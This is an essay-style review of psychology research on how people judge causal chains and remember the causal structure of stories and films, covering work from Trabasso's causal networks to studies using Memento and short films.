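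Two less interesting explanations are possible. One is that weak links make the whole chain weak. If A leads to B 70% of the time and B leads to C 70% of the time, A may lead to C by that path only 49% of the time. The other is that people can learn something about C from A even once they know B, in which case the chain omits part of the relation between A and C. In a later review, *Causal Mechanisms*, Johnson and Ahn (2017) report that the transitive and intransitive chains had equally strong links and that, in the intransitive chains, people learned nothing more about C from A once they knew B.

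Some of the answers may be right for reasons that have little to do with memory. Even without the wine, Brad would have gone to sleep that night and probably dreamed. Ned would have needed the toilet sooner or later. In these cases C doesn't clearly depend on A, and a careful philosopher might give the same low rating. The pregnancy chain is better evidence for islands. A woman who gets morning sickness after becoming pregnant through sex would normally not have had it without the sex, so the pair passes the necessity test, but people still don't call the sex a cause of the morning sickness.

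People also give inconsistent answers about physical systems. The same review describes an experiment by Lance Rips and Dedre Gentner about a pan of water in a closed room. Participants often said that a change in one quantity, such as air temperature, would change a second, and that a change in the second would change a third, but denied that a change in the first would change the third.

People also make the opposite mistake, adding a direct link when one variable affects another only through a third. In *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, participants tended to do this when working out which variables in a system affected which. They were right about such potential links only 16% of the time, against 33% by chance. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, 98 of 136 people drew a chain from one agent through another to the outcome, and 32 of those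 98 added an arrow straight from the first agent to the outcome. Neither result contradicts Johnson and Ahn, who asked whether A caused C, not whether it did so directly. But anyone who collects causal labels from viewers should make clear which question they are asking.

Combining causal links by rule is also risky. *Causal reasoning with forces* describes how people who hear that sanding causes dust and that dust prevents adhesion can infer that sanding prevents adhesion. The same rule fails for the boulder. Its fall caused the ducking, which prevented an injury, but the fall didn't prevent one.

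### Chains that pass through a person's decision

Stored mechanisms can't easily explain judgements about a mechanism someone has just learned about. Nagel and Stephan (2015), in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, gave 139 people a table of ten pupils in which gender predicted grades in a sports class. They rated, from 0 to 10, how appropriate it was to say that a pupil's gender was "crucial" for the grade. Half then read that the connection arose because one sex had developed more muscle or agility, and half read that it arose because the teacher liked one sex better.

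The rating for gender fell more when the teacher's favouritism was the explanation. Participants in both groups remembered similar probabilities, so they didn't think the statistical connection was weaker. They seem to have treated the teacher's preference as replacing gender as the explanation, although they knew that gender had determined whom the teacher liked.

A second experiment, with 201 people, tested whether any intentional action has this effect. At a funfair, a red light tells some passengers to leave a swing ride, and it comes on for the heavy ones. Participants read one of four explanations:

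- A built-in scale switches on the light when the load is too great.
- The operator switches it on to keep passengers safe.
- The operator dislikes heavy people and enjoys embarrassing them.
- A computer switches it on because of irregularities in the electricity supply, and the match with weight is a coincidence.

The rating for body weight fell no more with the safety-minded operator than with the scale. With the spiteful operator it fell further, about as much as when the match was a coincidence. Nagel and Stephan conclude that people see a decision as breaking the causal chain only when it violates a norm. They suggest this may be because a connection that depends on a norm violation is fragile. Almost any other teacher would have graded fairly, whereas muscles would work the same way in another school.

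The effects were small (r = 0.25 in the first experiment, and 0.17 for the spiteful operator compared with the scale). In the second experiment, the overall test for a difference in how the ratings changed was not significant (p = 0.11), although the planned comparisons were. "Crucial" also means something different from "caused", so someone could accept that a passenger's weight caused the light to come on but refuse to call it crucial, because that would seem to excuse the operator.

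### From neighbouring links to a whole video

Suppose a long video shows a pan catching fire and the cook smothering the flames with a lid. That evening, guests have dinner in the kitchen, and one of them leaves a scarf behind. The cook returns it the next day. Each event depends on the one before. Without the fire, the cook would not have reached for the lid. If the cook had not covered the burning pan, the kitchen would have burned and the guests would not have had dinner there. Without the dinner, the guest would not have left the scarf, and the cook would have had nothing to return.

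Yet the fire didn't cause the cook to return a scarf. The fire threatened the dinner and also prompted the action that saved it, as the boulder did with the hiker. Of the six indirect pairs in this chain, the three that start with the fire fail the necessity test. The other three pass, including the odd-sounding one from the lid to the scarf's return.

Stories often include threats that someone averts, so this isn't a rare exception. A model could therefore answer every question about neighbouring events correctly and still be wrong about whether the first event caused the last. In a chain of ten events, the order of the nine neighbouring pairs determines the order of all 45 pairs, but knowing the causal dependence between neighbours doesn't settle whether the events in the other 36 pairs are causally dependent.

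The links between adjacent events matter for explaining *how* one event led to another. *Poisoned Babies, Shot Fathers, and Ruined Experiments* (2023) presents experimental evidence for the principle that an indirect cause works only through events that it causes and that in turn cause the outcome. A false link therefore undermines an explanation that relies on it, though another causal chain may still connect the same two events.

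A test of whether the first event caused the last should include a question about that pair directly. If the last event would not have happened without the first, the first was a cause, however far apart they are in the video. Viewers may still hesitate to say so, since they tend to rate causal links as weaker when the events are far apart in a story. If the last event would have happened anyway, the test also needs a question about whether a backup cause would have produced it. There was a backup for the girl's throw but not for the pan fire, since without the fire the guests would simply have come to dinner.

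## How psychologists turned stories into causal networks

Johnson and Ahn tested chains of three events. Even a children's story has more events than that, and they rarely form a single line. From the mid-1970s, psychologists who studied reading looked for ways to diagram the causal structure of a whole story so they could compare it with what readers remembered.

### From a chain to a network

Psychologists first treated a story as a chain. In *The structure of episodes in memory*, Schank (1975) proposed that people organise the information in a text as sequences of episodes. The simplest kind is a *script*, a stock sequence such as eating in a restaurant. In 1980 John Black and Gordon Bower described story understanding as problem solving, in which the reader has to find a series of causal links from the opening to the final outcome.

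Cevasco and van den Broek (2019), in *Contributions of Causality Processing Models to the Study of Discourse Comprehension*, illustrate the chain model with a story about Pedro. He sees an advertisement for an iPhone, decides to get one, finds that he can't afford it, takes a delivery job, saves up, buys the phone and throws a party. A statement in the middle of the story belongs to the chain if it has at least one cause and at least one effect. If it has no effect, it is a *dead end*, typically an action that achieves nothing.

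They criticise this model for having no explicit test for a causal link, which leaves the analyst to rely on intuition, and for allowing each statement only one cause and one effect. Events in real stories often have several causes or effects. Fletcher, Arthur and Skeate analysed a simple story with 17 states and events and counted 23 causal and enabling relations among them. A single chain through 17 points has only 16 links, so it would leave out at least seven of those relations.

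Tom Trabasso dealt with both problems in three papers, written with Tom Secco and Paul van den Broek (1984), Linda Sperry (1985), and van den Broek again (1985). He and his co-authors adopted Mackie's necessity test and let a statement have any number of causes and effects. In the resulting causal network, the chain still appears as a path from the opening to the outcome.

### Drawing the network

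The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the story into states. Fletcher and Bloom use two rules for this. The end of a sentence always ends a state, and the end of a clause does so only if the clauses on either side of it have different causes or effects.
2. Take each pair of states and ask three questions. Did the supposed cause come first? Was it still in force when the effect happened? In the circumstances of the story, would the effect have failed to happen without it?
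3. Draw an arrow between two states that pass, unless the earlier one works entirely through some state in between.
4. Find the path from the opening to the outcome.
5. Mark the states that lead nowhere as dead ends.

Whether a cause is still "in force" matters mainly for goals. If Pedro had lost interest in the phone in May, his old wish for it couldn't explain a purchase in June.

The first two steps aren't fully independent, because the rule for clauses requires the analyst to have some idea of the causes before looking for them.

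### The Farmer and the Donkey

One of the stories Fletcher and Bloom used, "The Farmer and the Donkey", has ten sentences and 19 states, which makes 171 pairs to test. The table paraphrases the story and lists the links from one reasonable application of the procedure.

| State | What happens | Direct causes | Place in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a farmer | None | Path |
| 2 | He wants a stubborn donkey to go into his barn | 1 | Path |
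| 3 | He plans to make his dog bark | 2 | Path |
| 4 | He expects the noise to scare the donkey inside | Unclear | Unclear |
| 5 | The dog is lazy | None | Off the path |
| 6 | The dog won't bark | 3, 5 | Path |
| 7 | He asks his cat to scratch the dog | 3, 6 | Path |
| 8 | He expects a scratch to start the dog barking | Unclear | Unclear |
| 9 | He is unlucky again | None | Dead end |
| 10 | The cat won't do it | 7 | Path |
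| 11 | He plans to make the cat angry enough to scratch | 3, 10 | Path |
| 12 | He picks up a big stone | 11 | Path |
| 13 | He lets it fall on the cat's tail | 11, 12 | Path |
| 14 | The cat gets angry | 13 | Path |
| 15 | She scratches the dog | 14 | Path |
| 16 | The dog barks | 15 | Path |
| 17 | The noise terrifies the donkey | 16 | Path |
| 18 | The donkey jumps into the barn | 17 | Path |
| 19 | It stays there for days | 17, 18 | Dead end |

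Fourteen states lie on the path. The dog's laziness helps to explain why it won't bark, but nothing earlier in the story made the dog lazy, so no path from the opening includes that state. State 9 is more a comment on the cat's refusal than an event, and nothing depends on it. State 19 is a dead end if the outcome is the donkey entering the barn. If the outcome is instead the donkey's long stay, the path is one step longer.

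States 4 and 8, which give the beliefs behind the farmer's plan and his request, are hard to analyze. He wouldn't have asked the cat if he hadn't expected a scratch to work, so state 8 looks like a cause of state 7, even though the story mentions it afterwards. Here, presentation order differs from chronological order. State 4 is the second half of the thought in state 3, and the necessity test only works on distinct events. Careful analysts could disagree about both states.

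The path has 13 links, and the table lists six more. The plan to make the dog bark has four links, because it leads to the dog's refusal and is the reason for both the request to the cat and the later plan to anger her. Picking up the stone has only two. The chain model treats both states alike because they are on the chain, but the network model predicts that readers will remember the plan better.

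The story also shows a flaw in the theory. In the network model, as Cevasco and van den Broek describe it, necessity is transitive: if A is necessary for B and B for C, then A is necessary for C. But if the dog hadn't refused, it would have barked when the farmer first wanted it to, and the donkey would presumably have run into the barn then. The dog's refusal was necessary for the request to the cat, and each later step depended on the one before, but the refusal wasn't necessary for the outcome. Nor was the cat's refusal, because a willing cat would have scratched the dog straight away. The boulder that makes the hiker duck is the same kind of case.

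The path shows how the outcome came about. It isn't a list of the events without which the donkey would have stayed outside.

### Do readers see the same links?

The links in such a diagram are an analyst's judgements. In 1989 Trabasso, van den Broek and Suh tested whether untrained readers would agree with those judgements. In two experiments, readers rated how strongly pairs of clauses from four stories were related.

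The first experiment varied *causal distance*, the number of links between two clauses in the network. Ratings fell linearly as this distance grew. The decline was independent of how far apart the clauses were in time or in their references to the same people and things.

The second experiment varied the kind of link and the question. When judges applied the necessity test, they separated causal pairs from noncausal ones and rated all four kinds of link highly, with physical links highest, followed by motivational, psychological and enabling links. When judges were asked about causing instead, they rated enabling links clearly lower than the other three. Trabasso and his colleagues concluded that the ordinary idea of a cause involves sufficiency as well as necessity.

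The unlocked bicycle fits this pattern. The network therefore contains links that readers would not call causes, and anyone who collects causal judgements can get a different network by changing only the verb in the question.

*Construction of coherence in the comprehension of narratives* (Cevasco and Buralli, 2023) also reports that, in the same study, ratings were highest when a pair met all three conditions in the second step. Ratings fell more when the supposed cause came after its effect than when it wasn't necessary for the effect. Readers seem to treat order as a stricter requirement than necessity. This makes sense because people can often think of how an unnecessary event might have helped bring about an effect, but it's hard to imagine how a later event could have.

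Tapiero and colleagues later studied the effect of distance between sentences in a story. Participants rated pairs of sentences that were either adjacent or further apart. Some participants had not read the stories, while others had read them once or twice. Readers detected causal relations in both kinds of pairs, but distance affected how strong the relations seemed. A second reading tended to make the relations seem stronger only for adjacent pairs.

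That last result is a little surprising, because one might expect a second reading to help most with distant links, when the reader already knows which early details will matter. Perhaps people reread these short stories much as they first read them, one sentence after another.

The two studies' findings on distance are compatible. The 1989 study found that causal distance matters even after allowing for temporal distance, but it didn't rule out an effect of distance in the text.

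### Does a decline with distance support transitivity?

Trabasso and his colleagues took the ratings as evidence that causal relations are transitive. They are right in a weak sense. According to Cevasco and van den Broek, readers rated clauses several links apart higher than unrelated clauses. If readers connected only direct neighbours, they should have rated the distant clauses no higher.

But a strictly transitive relation, unlike a rating that drops with every link, doesn't weaken as the chain gets longer. The tap came before the dropped tray just as surely as it came before the phone, and adding twenty events in between wouldn't change that.

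The average could also fall for more than one reason. Each link might be slightly uncertain, so that the strength shrinks with each step. If each link has a strength of 0.9, the decline over a few steps is hard to distinguish from a straight line. Or readers might fully accept some distant pairs and reject others, rejecting a larger share as distance grows because a longer path is more likely to include something like the dog's refusal. Averaging over many pairs produces the same sloping line in both cases.

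Johnson and Ahn's results suggest that the second pattern is at least part of the explanation. Their chains were all the same length, but people accepted the indirect claim for only some of them. So the 1989 ratings are good evidence that readers connect events well beyond the nearest neighbour, but they don't justify assuming that the first event on a path caused the last.

### What readers remember

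Ratings show what people can work out when asked, but recall is a better test of what they do with a story when nobody has mentioned causes.

Two results from the 1984 and 1985 papers have held up well. Readers recall states on the path more often than dead ends, and they recall a state more often the more causal links it has. Cevasco and van den Broek list similar findings for summaries and for ratings of importance. Van den Broek, Elizabeth Lorch and Richard Thurlow later applied the same measures to *Sesame Street* stories in *Children's and adults' memory for television stories* (1996).

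Fletcher and Bloom repeated the recall test with smaller units of text. They had 48 students read eight ten-sentence stories once, at normal speed, and then write down all they could remember of the middle four stories. Each story was one of those four for half of the students and a filler for the other half. The students knew their memory would be tested. Fletcher and Bloom split the stories into *propositions*, units of meaning smaller than a clause, and calculated how often readers recalled each one.

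Taken alone, whether a proposition was on the path explained 24% of the variance in recall across propositions, and its number of causal links explained 22%. These figures overlap a good deal, and adding a third measure to the two gave a total of only 27%. The third measure, the number of other propositions that mentioned the same person, thing or event, explained 2% on its own and nothing once the causal measures were included. This measure matters because the leading rival theory, from Walter Kintsch and Teun van Dijk, held that shared references tie a text together in memory.

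These correlations could also arise if writers put their most vivid material on the causal path and readers remember it because it is vivid. In 1982, Richard Omanson addressed this by comparing the same events in different roles. People recalled them more often when they were part of the causal chain than when they were dead ends. In 1986, Van den Broek and Trabasso rewrote stories so that a character's main goal became a subgoal. As Cevasco and Buralli describe the result, readers left the demoted goal out of their summaries more often only if it had also lost causal links. These experiments are more convincing than the regressions because the event stays the same and only its place in the story changes.

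How quickly readers recall part of a story also depends more on causes than on order. O'Brien and Myers (1987), in *The role of causal connections in the retrieval of text*, had 40 students read 16 passages, each with one target word early on and another much later. In one passage, Cathy plans to buy a doll for her daughter and, many sentences afterwards, decides to buy a pie at a bakery. The students then answered questions such as what Cathy had bought at the bakery, and a timer recorded how long they took to start speaking.

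People took 1,937 milliseconds on average for the early words and 1,945 for the late ones, no real difference. If they had searched their memory by running through the story from the start, a late word like "pie" should have taken longer than an early one like "doll". The length of the passage didn't matter either. The causal network did predict the times, through measures such as the number of links between the story's first event and the one with the target word.

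O'Brien and Myers tried 11 possible predictors in this analysis on only 16 passages, and with so many predictors some will fit well by luck. However, they ran a second experiment with another 40 students, and across the two experiments the causal measures explained a substantial part of the differences while position in the text did not.

### What a reader keeps in mind

Readers take in a story one sentence at a time and can hold very little of it in short-term memory. Fletcher and Bloom asked how readers could still find the causal links that a network drawn on paper shows all at once.

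Psychologists started from Kintsch and van Dijk's theory, in which a reader carries a few propositions from each sentence to the next, and two propositions can become connected only if they are in short-term memory together. Propositions that stay there longer are also more likely to be recalled later. If the probability of recall is p after one sentence in short-term memory, it is 1 − (1 − p)^k after k sentences. With p = 0.3, the probability rises from 30% after one sentence to about 66% after three.

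Comprehension then depends on what the reader carries over. Kintsch and van Dijk proposed that readers keep the "leading edge", roughly the main topic plus the latest things said about it. Fletcher and Bloom proposed instead that readers keep the latest state in the causal chain, the most recent one with a cause in the story but no effect yet. A reader who has just learned that the cat won't help keeps that fact in mind, because whatever comes next will probably be a response to it.

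Under this rule, a reader of the donkey story holds states 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 13, 15 and 16 in turn, one at each of the nine breaks between sentences. All nine states are on the path in the table. Under the leading-edge rule, the reader no longer holds the request to the cat when she refuses, so the reader has to search long-term memory or miss the link.

Fletcher and Bloom compared four rules:

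| What the reader carries over | Causal links the reader can detect | Recall variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Latest state in the chain | 61% | 31% |
| Latest state and the current goal | 70% | 27% |
| Leading edge | 43% | 21% |
| Random propositions | Not reported | 18% |

The random rule explains nothing without the 28% of causal links that join states within the same sentence, where no memory is necessary.

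The rule of keeping the farmer's current goal in mind would let a reader make the most links, but the simpler rule predicts recall better. Fletcher and Bloom found this surprising, and suggested that keeping goals active takes too much effort. They suspected that readers bring a goal back only when a sentence doesn't follow from what came just before. According to Cevasco and Buralli, Suh reported evidence for this in 1989, showing that people recognised a goal faster right after a point in the story where they needed it.

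The difference between 31% and 27%, based on eight similarly structured stories, is too small to be conclusive, and even 31% leaves more than two-thirds of the variance in recall unexplained. Still, the model plausibly explains how people could build most of a causal network without ever considering all of it at once. It also implies that a reader's network usually lacks some of the links in the analyst's.

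### Links between distant statements

In *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts*, van den Broek and Lorch (1993) tested the chain model of a reader's memory. In this model, memory links only statements that are adjacent in the text. In a network, a statement can also have links to others much further back.

Researchers used priming to separate the effect of a causal relation between two events from the effect of their being next to each other in the text. People read short stories and then decided, as fast as they could, whether a given event (the target) had occurred in one of them. Just before each decision, they read another sentence, the prime, which was either a general reminder of the story or a specific event from it. The specific events varied in whether they were causally related to the target and whether they were next to it in the text.

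In all three experiments, people recognised the target faster after a causally related event than after an unrelated event or a general reminder. This was also true when the two events were not adjacent in the story. A network can explain this result, unlike a chain that links only neighbouring events.

Faster recognition doesn't prove that the reader stored the link during the first reading. Someone who sees "he asks the cat to scratch the dog" during the recognition test might work out then what it must have caused. But that would still be causal knowledge about separated events, so a simple chain can't explain the result in either case.

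The effect may depend on the type of story. In *The mental representation of narrative*, Waddill found causal priming in anecdotes about everyday events, and directly linked events produced more of it than indirectly linked ones. That matches the decline in the 1989 ratings. She found no causal priming in folk tales. People responded faster only to targets central to the tale's theme, and she proposed that readers organise folk tales around themes instead of local causes. This is a problem because researchers often test causal theories on folk tales.

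### How far can anyone trust a hand-drawn network?

People draw these networks by hand and usually defend them on the grounds that trained judges agree with one another. In the writing experiment by van den Broek and colleagues, the two judges agreed on 91% of decisions about whether a causal relation existed, 98% about which sentence was the cause, and 90% about whether the relation involved necessity, sufficiency or both.

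High agreement is less impressive when one answer is far more common than the others. About 86% of the sentences were causally related, so two judges who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree 76% of the time. Since 99% of the related sentences were effects, random labelling would produce about 98% agreement on direction, which is what the judges achieved. Only the 90% agreement is clearly good, since chance would produce about 49%. The judges also looked only at neighbouring sentences, while building a full network also requires judging pairs that are far apart.

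Published networks contain choices that are hard to defend. In the story about Pedro, he gets up early to have his afternoons free for his delivery job. Cevasco and van den Broek mark being free in the afternoons as a dead end, but he couldn't have done the job without it. Mark Langston and Trabasso's network for a story about a warrior called Ivan has an arrow from his being a great warrior to his hearing about a giant, although he would presumably have heard about the giant even if he weren't a great warrior.

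The rule for drawing direct links can matter even more. Langston and Trabasso state a strict version, in which two events have a direct link only if no event in between is both an effect of the first and a cause of the second. Under this rule, the farmer's plan to make the dog bark is no longer a direct cause of his request to the cat, because the dog's refusal comes in between. The network for the donkey story shrinks from 19 links to 15, and the plan goes from four links to two. Picking up the stone has at least as many, so the network no longer predicts that readers will remember the plan better. Langston and Trabasso don't always follow the rule themselves. Their network links Ivan's decision to kill the giant directly to his arrow hitting the giant, even though the shot comes in between.

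In 1999, Langston and Trabasso tried to turn the theory into a computer model. It starts from a hand-drawn network and gives each pair of clauses a strength of 7 minus the number of links on the shortest path between them, with a minimum of 0. The program then processes the story clause by clause and adjusts the strengths, which should finally match how readers connect the events.

In *Predicting Without Modeling* (2005), Frank, Koppen and colleagues showed that the program's adjustment of the strengths contributes nothing. They examined a study in which Trabasso and Bartolone had applied the program to a well-known story about a Mr Jones, who dies in a car crash on his way home. In one version he has taken an unusual route, and in another he has left work at an unusual time. Readers said how his family would complete a sentence beginning "If only". The program's final strengths explained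 82% of the variance in the answers, and the strengths it started with explained 81%. On a second set of stories, the figures were 88% after running the program and 89% before.

This happens because the update rule can only increase strengths, and it increases them most for connections that have been in the program longest. Early clauses therefore gain the most strength, and later ones hardly change. The initial strengths and the position in the story together accounted for 92.5% of the variance in the final strengths.

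This criticism doesn't apply to the network itself. Before the program ran, the network already predicted the answers well, though the first comparison had only eight data points and the second only four. Frank and colleagues also accept Trabasso and Bartolone's finding that readers of the story were more likely to wish an unusual action hadn't happened if the text had explained it.

The formula for the initial strengths also has problems. In the donkey story, the shortest path from the farmer's wish to its fulfilment has eight links, so the pair gets a strength of 0, the same as two unconnected events. The strengths also ignore the direction of the arrows. When a woman pulled the switch, the lamp and the fan went off. Each is one link from the switch, so they are two links from each other and get a strength of 5, as much as a real cause two links before its effect. The program also can't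 be used to discover that the switch controls either of them, because a person has to do all the causal reasoning before it starts.

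## Memory for films: does recall follow order or cause?

Readers of written stories remember events with many causal links better than events with few. It's harder to tell whether film viewers do the same, because most films show a cause shortly before its effect. Someone who has watched the kitchen clip might say, "He left the tap on, the sink overflowed, he slipped and he dropped the tray," whether they were following the causes or simply replaying the clip from the beginning.

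A film can show events out of chronological order, and it can put unrelated events between a cause and its effect. Studies of films that do neither can show which events people remember, but they can't show much about why people mention them in a particular order.

### Ten short films

Lee and Chen (2022), in *Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events*, had 21 people watch ten short films in a brain scanner and then describe the plots aloud. Six moved their heads too much, which left 15 for the analysis. The films lasted two to eight minutes, half had no dialogue, and an independent coder divided them into 202 events. Participants could recount the events in any order and got no prompts. On average they talked for 32 minutes and mentioned 78% of the events in the films they recalled.

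People recalled the events of each film almost perfectly in order. The average rank correlation (rho) between the order of events in a film and the order of recall was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Someone who recalled 16 events would score 0.97 by telling one event four places too early and the rest in order.

People recalled the films themselves in a much looser order, with an average correlation of 0.52 and large differences between people. No film led to another, so this contrast would be expected if causal links help people keep events in order. But it could also arise because each film was a unit with its own title, and people usually tell a story from the beginning, whatever order they remember it in.

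An event's position made no clear difference to whether people recalled it. People who learn a list of unrelated words tend to remember the first and last few best, but these viewers remembered the beginning, middle and end of a film about equally well. The number and strength of an event's causal links did matter. Lee and Chen measured these in three steps:

1. Twelve or thirteen coders watched each film and listed the pairs of events in which something in one was a strong cause of something in the other.
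2. The strength of a link was the share of coders who listed that pair.
3. An event's *causal centrality* was the sum of the strengths of all its links, rescaled so that events could be compared within a film.

Suppose 6 of 12 coders link the tap to the overflow, 9 link the overflow to the slip, and nobody links the overflow to anything else. Before rescaling, the overflow scores 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. The phone scores 0 because nobody links it to any other event. The main measure ignores which event is the cause and which is the effect, but a version that included direction gave very similar results.

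Causal centrality correlated with the share of people who recalled an event (r = 0.29). This accounts for only about 8% of the variance, but people recalled the most central 40% of events in each film more often than the least central 40%, by 10 to 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

Events with many causal links also tend to resemble other events in the film, because they involve the same people and places. Lee and Chen therefore used a language model to measure how similar the written descriptions of the events were. Similarity also predicted recall, but causal centrality still predicted it after they controlled for similarity, and had the larger effect. They found the same pattern in an online study in which 393 people each watched one of ten new films and wrote down what happened. *Interactive narratives reveal the personalizing effect of agency on episodic memory* applied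 their method to interactive stories and also found that both similarity and causal centrality predicted recall.

### How much the coders agreed

The coders often disagreed about causes. Of the pairs that at least one of two coders listed, both listed only 31% on average. Centrality scores from different coders' lists correlated at just 0.34.

The weak agreement between coders is less of a problem for the study, which pools their scores, than for anyone who treats one person's list of causes as the correct account of a film. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, 13 coders who correlate at 0.34 produce a pooled score with a reliability of about 0.87.

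Coders may also have missed enabling links, because they were asked to look for *strong* causes instead of applying the necessity test.

The coders placed most causal links between adjacent events, although only 19 of the 190 pairs of events in a 20-event film are adjacent. The causal networks of these films were therefore close to simple chains. The next event in the film was often also the next event in the chain, so the near-perfect order of recall is consistent with recall following either temporal order or causal links.

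People were also retelling a story to someone, so they may have mentioned central events because the plot makes no sense without them, not because they remembered them better. The brain scans are some evidence against this. The hippocampus, a brain region that helps form memories, responded more strongly just after a central event had ended, while people were still watching. That analysis measured centrality by similarity of content, but Lee and Chen report that causal centrality had broadly comparable effects on brain activity. The hippocampal response explained only a small part of the advantage in recall, so the retelling may still have contributed.

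### *Memento* and the order of scenes

The film *Memento* follows a man who can't form new memories. Its main storyline runs backwards, scene by scene, so viewers usually see an effect before its cause. A second storyline, in black and white, runs forwards between these scenes.

In *Causal and Chronological Relationships Predict Memory Organization for Nonlinear Narratives*, Antony, Lozano and colleagues (2024) used the film to study how people move from one scene to the next when they recall it. They compared four strategies. The table applies each one to a version of the kitchen clip with its five events in reverse, from the dropped tray to the tap.

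| Strategy | What people recall next | After the overflow | After the tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The event shown next | Phone | Nothing, because the tap comes last |
| Semantic | The most similar event | Probably the tap | Probably the overflow |
| Chronological | The event that happened next | Slip | Phone |
| Causal | An event that this one brought about | Slip | Overflow |

"Temporal" here means presentation order, which can be confusing because chronological order is also an order in time.

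Participants watched the film under different instructions and in different presentation orders. According to an earlier conference summary, *'Memento' Memory* (Antony, Lozano and colleagues, 2024), one group recalled the film freely, another tried to recall it in the order shown, and a third tried to recall it in chronological order. The researchers also collected ratings of the causal connection between each pair of scenes and measured how similar the scenes were.

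The causal and chronological strategies explained the order of recall better than the semantic and temporal ones. They did better than the temporal strategy even among people told to recall the scenes as presented. The instructions had a modest effect.

People who recall a list of words usually move forwards through it. But after recalling a scene from *Memento*, viewers were more likely to jump to one shown shortly before it than to one shown shortly after. The film shows its main storyline in reverse, so moving back through those scenes follows the order of the story. Presentation order still had a marginal effect on recall.

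This is good evidence that viewers rearrange a film in memory instead of replaying it, but not that they preferred the rearranged version. People who tried to use presentation order and failed may have found that order hard to remember because the plot contained few clues to it.

The study is much less decisive about whether they rearranged the film by cause or by chronology. Reversing a clip separates presentation order from causal and chronological order, but it doesn't separate those two from each other. In the table, both orders lead from the overflow to the slip, and they differ after the tap only because of the irrelevant phone call. Researchers would need a film with many such events to tell which order people follow, and a thriller is unlikely to have them because nearly every scene matters to the plot.

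Antony and colleagues say that their results underscore the "fundamental nature of causal structure", but chronology did as much as causal structure to override presentation order in recall. Their conference summary calls chronological order the dominant one in all three groups. Causes may still deserve some of the credit, because viewers have to work out the chronology of *Memento*, and causes are an obvious way to do it. But the backward scenes overlap slightly, so viewers can also connect them by noticing a repeated moment.

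### Subplots that continue later

A subplot can separate cause from adjacency in another way, because it stops and then resumes after other events. *Narratives bridge the divide between distant events in episodic memory* (Cohn-Sheehy, Delarazan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Kramer pickets a bagel shop, and much later he leaves a dinner party to bake bagels. Viewers can infer that he was on strike and has gone back to work, despite the scenes in between.

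Their own experiments used recorded stories in which minor characters each appeared twice, 6 to 12 minutes apart. For some characters, the two events formed a single story, while for others they had only the character in common. The researchers wrote two coherent pairs for each character and made the unrelated pairs by taking the first event from one and the second from the other, so the same event could be part of a coherent pair for one listener and an unrelated pair for another. Lee and Chen couldn't do this with finished films, in which a vivid event might have had many links and also been easy to remember.

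In *Narrative coherence warps the timeline of recalled naturalistic events*, Delarazan, Bosak and colleagues (2026) used picture stories with several subplots. In three tasks with 36 to 39 people each, participants recalled coherent stories better than unrelated ones, however far apart the events were. When they could recall events in any order, they also tended to put the two halves of a coherent subplot next to each other, even though other events had separated them.

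This goes beyond the *Memento* result, because someone who moved to the next event in time would not skip the events in between. But two scenes can form a coherent pair by belonging to the same situation, without the first causing the second, and the unrelated pairs lacked both kinds of connection. The experiment shows that people connect events by meaning across a gap, and causation is probably only part of that meaning.

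Causal links may also change how far apart events seem. In *Causality and agency shape memory for a real-life dynamic social experience*, people who had played a real-life puzzle game remembered causally related events as closer together in time than unrelated events that were equally far apart, and the difference grew after a delay. If film viewers do the same, remembering causal links correctly could make their memory for timing worse.

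Not every experiment finds that causal structure helps recall. *Investigating the Differential Effects of Narrativization and Causal Structure of Stories* (Born, 2025), a master's thesis, compared four texts that varied in whether they read like a story or an explanation and whether their causal structure was strong or weak. People recalled more from the texts that read like stories, but causal structure made no significant difference. With only four texts, the subject of one could hide an effect, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result.

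 Arslan and Kominsky (2024), in *Causal coherence improves episodic memory of dynamic events*, reached the opposite result with moving scenes instead of texts.

### Do causes or effects make an event memorable?

An event can have many causal links because it has many causes or many effects. Antony and colleagues found that links to causes predicted memory for a scene of *Memento* better than links to effects did. *Different kinds of causality in event cognition* (Parra and Radvansky, 2026) reanalysed three data sets on written stories and novels and found the reverse.

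The table gives their odds ratios. A ratio of 1.66 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of effects multiplied the odds of remembering an event by 1.66, which would raise a 50% chance to about 62%.

| Material and test | People tested | More causes | More effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories, free recall | 89 | 1.18 | 1.66 |
| Novels read earlier, multiple choice | 230 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
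| Novels read earlier, first day of testing | 201 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Same people and novels, next day | 201 | 1.14 | 1.18 |

Effects mattered significantly more in every row but the last. Parra and Radvansky also mention an unpublished study of memory for the 2016 US presidential election, which found the same pattern for real events.

In older studies, the consequences of actions were among the best-remembered parts of a story. These studies have been cited as evidence that people remember events better when the events have consequences. They don't clearly support that claim, because a consequence has at least one cause but may have no consequences of its own.

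Their preferred explanation is that an effect reminds people of its cause. When the man slips, the viewer thinks back to the overflow. Each reminder strengthens the memory of the cause, so an event with many effects should be remembered better.

This explanation might also account for *Memento*. In an ordinary story, viewers see a cause before its effects, so reminders would favour events with many effects. The backward storyline of *Memento* shows the effect first. The film opens with a killing and gives the reasons later, so each new reason should remind viewers of the killing, and reminders would favour events with many causes. If so, the recall advantage for events with many causes should shrink or disappear when people watch the scenes in chronological order.

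Parra and Radvansky acknowledge another possible explanation besides reminders, which is that striking events may simply have more consequences. Falling off a bicycle can lead to a broken arm, a trip to hospital and months of walking, but people would probably remember the fall anyway. Viewers can also often tell that an event will matter before they see its consequences. When Lee and Chen stopped their films after each event and asked first-time viewers how important it was, the answers correlated at 0.67 with ratings from people who had seen the whole film. Viewers may therefore pay more attention to such an event from the start.

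In a further experiment with 120 students, *Causal Connections Predict Event Memory* (Parra and Radvansky, 2026) tested four explanations by changing the structure of stories: reminders, mental effort, the completion of an event, and uniqueness.

### Young children

Very young children can't describe a film, so researchers often show them a series of actions with toys and let them copy it. In 1989, Patricia Bauer and Jean Mandler used this method with children aged one to two. In some sequences each step made the next possible, as when someone puts a ball in a cup, covers it with a second cup and shakes the two to make a rattle. In others the order was arbitrary. The children reproduced the order better when each step enabled the next.

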